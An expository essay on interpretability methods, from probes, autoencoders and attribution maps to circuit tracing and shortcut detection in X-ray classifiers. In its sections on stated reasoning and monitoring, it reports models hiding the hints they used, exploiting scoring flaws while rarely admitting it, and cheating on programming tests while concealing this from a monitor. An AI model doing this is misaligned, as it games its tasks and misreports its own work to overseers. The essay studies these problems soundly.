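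Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025, when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests that differed from the training examples. Linear probes worked very well and needed little compute, while autoencoders did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues tried to detect whether a model recognises that a question can be answered, and also found that probes outperformed autoencoder features.

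These results count against using autoencoders to detect a known concept, but a linear probe has an advantage at that task because it is trained on labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought of. The asthma rule shows why that would be valuable, since nobody in the 1990s could have trained a probe for it without first suspecting it. But autoencoders give different results on each run, so researchers need to test each discovery by other means.

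### Predicting which rule a network follows

In one small setting, researchers have predicted from activations which of two rules a network would follow on unfamiliar data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. A network could get every training example right by checking either that there were as many opening as closing parentheses or that they were properly nested. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings similar to the training examples.

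The counting and nesting rules give different answers for strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't properly nested. On these strings, some networks applied the counting rule and others the nesting rule. Li and colleagues then examined the networks' attention, which determines how strongly each position in a string contributes to later calculations. In some networks, attention on ordinary strings tracked the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Those networks usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings.

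This is close to what a hospital would want to know about a pneumonia network, and is a counterexample to Lee and colleagues' low rating of attention methods for prediction. The result didn't depend on finding the mechanism behind the rule. When the researchers switched off the parts with this attention pattern, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. The pattern was a sign of the rule, as a fever is a sign of infection. But Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of networks to compare, whereas a hospital usually has one network and doesn't know which rules to consider.

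A third group of networks judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. This shortcut would misclassify half the "no" strings in the ordinary data, so the networks couldn't have been using it there. They had apparently learned it early in training and then learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. A list of the knowledge these networks used on ordinary data would have left out the rule that determined their answers on unfamiliar strings.

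### Concepts a model can put into words

The strongest recent evidence that researchers can find concepts a large model uses comes from Anthropic's work on its own Claude models. In July 2026 Gurnee and co-authors published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a given set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer they calculate

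J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

J is a table of how much each final activation changes, on average, when an activation at an earlier layer changes slightly. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts makes J reflect the usual effect rather than the effect in one sentence. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's normal output step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary.

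When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers then swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, changing nothing else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

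Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8". They compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different layers. The concept swap took effect earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

Another experiment shows that a representation can be present during a task without the model relying on it. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and four kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. When they swapped it for "French", the model named French as the passage's language and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Only naming the language and answering questions about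 it depended on the representation the researchers had changed.

For each hidden concept, the researchers also built an ordinary concept direction by averaging activations over sentences that implied the concept. Only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance lay in the part that the lens could express as a few words. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. So most of a concept direction may have little to do with how the model reasons about the concept.

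These are a developer's results on its own models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reproduced a small example on one of them in *J-Space*. The reproduction is a useful check on the method but doesn't test most of the findings. Anthropic has also used the lens in safety audits.

### How complete is the inventory?

The Jacobian lens finds only part of what a model has learned. At any moment, the part of the activations that it can express as a few words accounts for at most 10% of their variance. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge the lens finds, because a small part of the activations can matter a great deal, as the swaps showed. But the lens does miss some knowledge that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed no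 numbers until the researchers asked about the length or set a task that required it.

The lens has other gaps. It scores each word or piece of a word separately, so a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up only as its parts. It also doesn't show how the concepts in a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" are connected. Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing that can be put into words.

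No current method produces a nearly complete list of what a large network has learned, and nobody knows how much the existing lists miss. Autoencoders produce the longest lists, but these change with the starting weights and the training text. Probes are more dependable, but each one tests only for something researchers have already thought to look for.

An incomplete list of what a network has learned can still give a hospital a reason to reject it. The network relies on a shortcut if its activations contain information about the scanner marker and changing only that information changes its diagnoses on images where the marker and the illness are unrelated. Failing to find such information gives much weaker grounds for approval. For example, a search for information about the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays would not reveal that a network recognised the hospital from the rest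 of the image.

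## Can we tell why it gave a particular answer?

A list of what a network has learned doesn't show which item on it led to a particular answer. Most methods for finding out score each part of the input by how much it affected the answer. Others trace the steps inside the network, and people can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. All these approaches can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong, so researchers have had to invent ways to test them.

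### Gradients

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to an output. The simplest kind is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input number changes. Near the input (1, 0), the first output of the small network introduced at the start is y₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂, so its gradient there is (4, −2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.04, and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.02. For an image, software computes a gradient for every pixel and displays them as a heat map, often called a saliency map.

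A gradient describes only very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − σ(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output depends only on x. If x were the brightness of the scanner marker, the gradient map would be blank for a bright marker, even if the network relied entirely on it.

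Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. In their review of explanation methods, *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed an image classifier successive frames from a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the prediction did. Similarly, two almost identical X-rays could get the same diagnosis but quite different gradient maps. The SmoothGrad method reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image.

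### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Sundararajan and co-authors' own method, integrated gradients, deals with the flat region by comparing the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

score for input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

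In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients scores always add up to this change, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a cost among the players who share it. To use them on a network, we start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes each time. An input's score is the average change in the output when that input is switched, taken over every possible order of switching. These scores are also complete.

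The two methods can disagree even with two inputs. Sundararajan and co-authors give the example of min(x₁, x₂), a function that returns the smaller of its inputs. If a network scored pneumonia this way from clouding (x₁ = 1) and fever (x₂ = 3), with a baseline of zero for both, the output would be 1.

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), fever is always three times clouding, so the output equals clouding. Integrated gradients therefore give clouding a score of 1 and fever a score of 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which we can switch on the inputs. If we switch on clouding first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and rises to 1 only when we add fever, so fever scores 1. In the other order clouding scores 1, so each averages 0.5.

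A third option is occlusion, which removes one input at a time and records how far the output falls. Here, removing either sign drops the output to zero, so each scores 1.

| Method | Clouding | Fever | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | What would a slight change do? |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | Which input drives the output along the straight line? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | What does each sign add, averaged over both orders? |
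| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | What would happen without this sign? |

None of these numbers is a mistake, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer integrated gradients or Shapley values here. But a reader can mistake one for the answer to a different question. A doctor who sees a score of 0 for fever may conclude that it didn't matter, but without fever the network's output would have been 0. If she sees 0.5 and concludes that a slightly lower fever would have lowered the output, she is also wrong, because the output stays at 1 until fever falls below 1.

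Such disagreements also occur with functions that are not contrived. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) finds them for max(x₁, x₂), which arises naturally in networks built with σ, and for terms such as x₁x₂². With a baseline of zero, Shapley values split x₁x₂² equally between x₁ and x₂, while integrated gradients give a third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. The two methods agree on the plain product x₁x₂.

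Mathematical proofs don't settle which method to use. Integrated gradients are provably the only scores of their type that meet a list of reasonable requirements, such as giving equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of these methods, points out that each such proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a uniqueness proof for SHAP, the best-known use of Shapley values on models.

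Anyone who chooses Shapley values still has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares two answers. One replaces the absent input with a baseline value, as above. The other averages the model's output over all the training cases that have the same values for the inputs still present.

They use a model that outputs x₂² and ignores x₁ to show how the two versions differ. In nearly all the training data, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, both inputs are 5 and the output is 25. Knowing that either input is 5 is enough to identify this case, so the averaging version splits the 22.5 difference from the average output equally between the inputs. This gives x₁ a score of 11.25, though the model never uses it. The baseline version gives x₁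 a score of zero.

The same thing happened with real data when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten inputs. The model used only three of them, but the averaging version also gave scores to the other seven. An auditor relying on such scores could wrongly conclude that a lender's model uses race. The score of 11.25 is still informative, because knowing x₁ helps predict the output, but it describes the data rather than the model's rule.

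### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

A map that explains a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on a network trained to recognise everyday objects and animals. They replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage.

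Maps of plain gradients changed a great deal, as did maps from GradCAM, which highlights regions of the image using activations in one of the network's last layers. But two other popular methods produced almost the same maps whatever happened to the weights. One was guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and the other combined guided backpropagation with GradCAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes in a picture without using a network.

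Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of weights had been randomized. However, the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, bore almost no relation to the original signs as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, bright parts of the picture stand out even if the gradients are meaningless.

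Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training images. These networks could only guess on new images, yet their integrated-gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the digits clearly. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. A doctor could make the same error by approving of a map because it highlights the lungs, which may be highlighted only because they are the brightest part of the image.

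*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, disputes part of this and argues that the results depend on the images used in the test. If a picture has a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. When the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, the maps picked out the right object and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The researchers still accept that a map which doesn't depend on the network can't explain it. But passing the test shows only that a method's maps depend on the network's weights, not that they are faithful.

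### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can safely infer from attribution scores. They consider questions about how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether its output would change if a watermark on an X-ray were slightly different. Their theorem holds under these conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.
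- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. A black image, for example, is usually far from any real X-ray.
- The models under consideration are varied enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks built with σ can do this if they are large enough.

Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores whether a model is sensitive to the watermark. Let its sensitivity be the lowest probability with which it flags any model that is sensitive, and its specificity the lowest probability with which it clears any model that isn't. Then

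specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule based on the scores has at least a 90% chance of flagging any sensitive model, it can't guarantee more than a 10% chance of clearing an insensitive one. Flagging 90% of models at random, without looking at the scores, would do as well.

We can see why from a model with a single input, x. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 10, completeness forces the score to be f(10) − f(0). Suppose one model's output climbs steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 10, and keeps climbing. Another's also starts at 0, but climbs to 2 at x = 9, then falls through 1 at x = 10 and keeps falling. Both get a score of 1, but a slight increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A model whose output returns to its baseline value at x = 10 gets a score of 0, however steeply it is falling there. The user wants to know how the output changes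 near x = 10, but the score depends on the output at a distant baseline.

The theorem is about the worst case, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested real networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks on each and checked the scores against what happened when they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around one input) did much better on some tables but no better than chance on images.

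The image result may make attribution maps look less reliable than they are in practice. It treats each pixel as a feature, whereas a doctor looks at whole regions, so it doesn't settle whether a bright patch over the scanner marker would mislead her. I still wouldn't accept an attribution map as proof that a network ignores the marker.

Despite the theorem, the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes, and in a linear model all these methods give the right answer. Anyone who can run a model can also test how its output responds to changes in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a watermark covering ten pixels. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of models whose output moves by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows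 exponentially with the number of pixels, so this test can't replace a map of the whole image. But cropping out a suspected marker takes only one extra run, and a map can still help in choosing what to crop.

### Causal interventions on circuits

Attribution treats a network as a function from inputs to outputs and leaves out the steps between them. A circuit is a set of connected internal components proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Researchers commonly look for a circuit by running the network on two inputs and copying an activation from one run into the other.

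In the small network, the input (1, 0) gives activations z₁ to z₄ of 1, 1, 4 and 1, and a second output of −9. The input (0, 1) gives activations of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and a second output of −2. z₁ is the same in both runs, so the difference can reach the later units only through z₂. If we copy z₃ from the second run into the first, the output changes from −9 to −3. If we copy z₄ instead, it changes to −8. So 6 of the total difference of 7 passes through z₃, and 1 passes through z₄.

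This is harder in a language model, because there are far too many units and one unit may take part in many unrelated tasks. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which works with features instead of units. For a single prompt it goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a set of features to imitate one type of component in the model. These features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they predict what the components will output instead of rebuilding the activations they were given.
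2. The researchers put the features in place of the components and run the prompt. They keep attention fixed as it was in the original model and add a correction wherever the imitation is inaccurate, so that the final output is exactly the same.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the answer. Because attention is fixed, these contributions are simple sums.
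4. They discard the weak connections, then name the remaining features and group similar ones, partly by hand.
5. They suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the diagram predicts.

The last step tests whether the explanation is faithful to the network. The earlier steps describe the imitation, which could in principle reach the same answer in a different way than the network does.

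### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other computed the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

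When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This explanation is plausible and gives the right sum, but the tracing found no such steps. The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do addition by whatever means got the answers right.

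Anthropic's researchers describe several limits of their tracing method. They got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are mostly successes. Without the corrections, their largest set of features led to the same next word as the original model only about half the time, so the corrections can hide much of the computation. Because the method holds attention fixed, a diagram can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model's attention linked those words. Each diagram also applies to only one prompt, and the same model may answer a similar question in another way.

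### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass every causal test. In 2025, Méloux and co-authors studied this in networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to search exhaustively. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network, more than one fitted.

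Redundancy can hide which units a network depends on. Suppose two units, u₁ and u₂, both equal 1 when an X-ray has a scanner marker and 0 when it doesn't, and the network answers "pneumonia" if u₁ + u₂ is at least 1. The circuit from u₁ to the answer reproduces all the network's diagnoses, and so does the circuit from u₂. If researchers switch off either unit alone, no diagnosis changes, and they might conclude that the unit does nothing. They have to switch off both to see that the network depends on them.

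Lee and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because several features can appear to influence one behaviour and researchers have no principled way to decide which is the true cause. How much it matters depends on what people want to do. A hospital deciding whether to buy the network would make the same decision from either circuit, because both run from the marker to the diagnosis. But a developer who found only the first circuit and deleted u₁ would wrongly believe the shortcut was gone. If two circuits used different information from the image, even the hospital couldn't draw a conclusion without further tests.

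We don't know how common such ambiguity is in large models, because nobody can search every possible circuit in them. Anyone who presents a circuit as the reason for an answer should at least look for alternatives, but few published examples include such a search.

### Stated reasoning and hidden hints

A language model's stated reasoning is the explanation or step-by-step working that it writes out. Claude explained its addition after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer can depend on it. If a model can't do a long calculation without writing out the steps, those steps are part of how it reaches the answer. But a model can also write sensible steps and base its answer on something it doesn't mention.

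In 2025 Chen and co-authors at Anthropic tested how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. Others were suspect, such as a message that revealed the answer and said the model had gained unauthorised access to it. The researchers looked at questions where the model switched to the hinted answer, because the hint had almost certainly caused the change, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

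Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, Chen and co-authors trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring gave them full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These results show that a factor's absence from a model's written reasoning is poor evidence that it played no part in the answer. If the reasoning discussed only a patient's symptoms, a doctor couldn't rule out that the model had also used a colleague's note in the patient's file. But the tests are narrow. A model can use a hint without working through any steps, so it has little need to write about it, though the same model might have to write out its reasoning on a harder task. The tests also used only models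 from early 2025.

Newer models are harder to test this way because hints mislead them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

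Mayne and colleagues propose a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related questions. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer, which is itself a language model, then predicts the first model's answer about a patient who differs in one or two details. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

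(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, and the score is 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made the observer less accurate.

One study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped observers for every model, with scores between 0.11 and 0.37, and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Observers gained most on diabetes diagnosis and least on moral dilemmas.

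To test whether the models had special knowledge of themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements helped observers slightly less. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 0.359 with the models' own explanations and 0.317 with the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take this difference, which appeared in all five families, as evidence of self-knowledge. But the replacements still provided most of the benefit, even though they came from models with no access to the original model's internals, so any sensible account of why someone might give that answer seems to help.

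Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so it spared the women both times, though nothing in its explanation suggested it would.

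When models predicted people's income, their explanations were misleading more often if the related question changed a person's education or occupation, but not if it changed sex, race or age. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they weighed the details that mattered most to the task, and most of the failures don't look like attempts to hide a bias.

A high score on this test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 would score high, because anyone who followed it would correctly predict that the model answers 94 to 36 + 58. But a developer who relied on that explanation to repair the model's arithmetic would look for a carrying step that isn't there.

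### Rules that don't fit

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 classified points on a flat surface in 20 tasks, after seeing 60 labelled examples in each. The points formed patterns such as circles, spirals and chequerboards. The researchers asked the model for its answers and the rule it had used, then drew the boundary that the rule implied.

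| Tasks | Do the answers match the pattern? | Does the stated rule match it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Largely | No |
| 10 | No | No |

In 14 of the 20 tasks, the rule the model stated didn't match the true pattern in the data. This comparison doesn't show whether the model followed the rule. In ten of those tasks the answers were wrong too, so the model may have followed a bad rule and described it accurately. The other four tasks give the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the answers largely fitted the true pattern and the stated rule can't account for them.

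A correct rule may also be unfaithful. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that on these tasks the model's answers closely resembled those of methods that label a new point according to nearby examples. The best match agreed with the model on 91.6% of points. A model that gives the rule "points inside the circle are red" may therefore describe the pattern correctly but label each point by comparing it with its neighbours. This is only a possibility, because different mechanisms can produce similar answers.

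### Reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct

Developers also check a model's stated reasoning for signs that it is cheating or planning something harmful. Incomplete reasoning can still serve this purpose if it shows such signs often enough for a monitor, usually another language model, to notice.

In 2025, Baker and co-authors at OpenAI monitored the reasoning of a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model often explicitly stated its plan to cheat in its reasoning, and a monitor that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one given only the model's actions. OpenAI ran broader tests later that year and again found that monitors did better with access to the reasoning. It also found that longer reasoning made misconduct easier to detect.

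This is consistent with the hint experiments. A model can use a hint without writing anything about it, but it may need to work out in writing how to cheat at a long programming task. Monitoring is therefore likely to work best on misconduct that takes planning, and worst on a simple bias such as sparing the women in both versions of the dilemma.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also stop working because of how developers train the model. When Baker and co-authors penalised a model for writing about cheating, it cheated less at first. With enough of this training, it often cheated again but no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning, and the monitor missed most of it. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning, even though this means leaving some objectionable thoughts in place.

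## Do explanations expose faults that tests miss?

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs for training and testing image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a small tag naming their source. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that scored very well on this collection but relied mainly on the tag to recognise horses. Relying on the tag raises the score on an ordinary test because the test pictures come from the same collection.

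### Horses, aeroplanes and a pinball machine

The researchers noticed the tag by looking at heat maps. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the classifier's score for "horse" and divides that score among the pixels. On some horse pictures, the map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting out the tag made the score for "horse" drop sharply, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

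This classifier was an older kind of model, not a neural network. A neural network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output. Both models had excellent test scores, so the heat maps revealed a difference that the scores had not.

The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the edges of oblong ones. In aeroplane pictures this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found the shortcut only when a program sorted the maps into groups of similar ones, which left them a few groups to look at instead of thousands of maps. Changing how the software filled in the edges then strongly affected the network's output.

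Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This strategy would do very well on a test that counts points, but so much nudging would soon end the game on a real pinball machine.

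So explanations can expose faults that nobody suspected. We can't tell from these examples how often they do, because nobody knows how many other shortcuts the same maps didn't show.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what such networks learn. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even in the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

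The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from familiar sources and badly on the other data. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other reasons for the drop. It remained when they used simpler models, and when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

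The external test alone showed that the networks were unreliable, and the explanations helped to show why. Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues then trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks altered the lungs, as hoped, but they also added or removed the letters and changed the brightness of the borders.

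The researchers tested these clues by editing images. They swapped the side markers between a positive patient's X-ray and a negative patient's. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture multiplied the odds by about 700.

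The edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps. DeGrave and colleagues chose a relative of integrated gradients partly because it is mathematically guaranteed to give credit only to pixels that matter, but a later theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues casts doubt on what we can infer from such scores.

The explanations also raised doubts about the performance that the networks maintained on the external test. The networks used the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish data. Suppose that two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed and the others standing up. A network trained at the first hospital could pass an external test at the second by detecting beds alone, then fail at a third hospital that X-rays everyone in bed. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such models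 in clinics. Their results show that an external test can miss a shortcut, but recognising position as a shortcut required knowledge of X-rays.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, that difference is a shortcut in the data. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This check is useful before anyone trains a model, but it covers only differences that somebody has thought of.

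In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek warned that a system may appear to behave well if people look at only a handful of X-rays. A small sample is more likely to miss a rare clue. If a clue appears in a fifth of the images, as the horse tag did, someone who looks at heat maps for ten random images has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one image in a hundred, the chance is just under 10%.

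### Planted shortcuts

To measure how well explanations reveal shortcuts, researchers need networks whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such networks by adding a false clue to the training images of one class. The clue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

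A network counted as relying on the clue if adding the clue to images of other classes switched more than 85% of its answers to the class that went with the clue. It counted as clean if fewer than 10% switched. The comparison covered four kinds of heat map, as well as TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a chosen concept, and influence functions, which rank training images by how much they affected an answer.

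When a picture contained a tag that the network relied on, the heat maps usually highlighted the tag, but they also highlighted it for clean networks. The figures below measure how similar the average map was to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, clean | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
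| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, a bright tag on the map is almost no evidence of whether the network uses the tag. The gradient maps even resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network was clean. Someone who found a tag this way would still have to remove it from the photograph and see whether the network's answer changed, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses.

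None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blurred background. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it was also unreliable at detecting the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, the network with the shortcut looked the same as the clean one.

Adebayo and colleagues were mainly interested in an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. They simulated her situation by explaining only images without the clue, and concluded that the heat maps would not alert her to a tag. That is a harsh test, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. An investigator who looks through the training images will probably find some tagged ones, which may be why heat maps worked in the horse example.

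The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. For three of the four methods, the two kinds of network produced maps of untagged hand X-rays with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. The maps therefore differed, but an investigator would need a clean network to compare with, and maps from two clean networks might differ just as much.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

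| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

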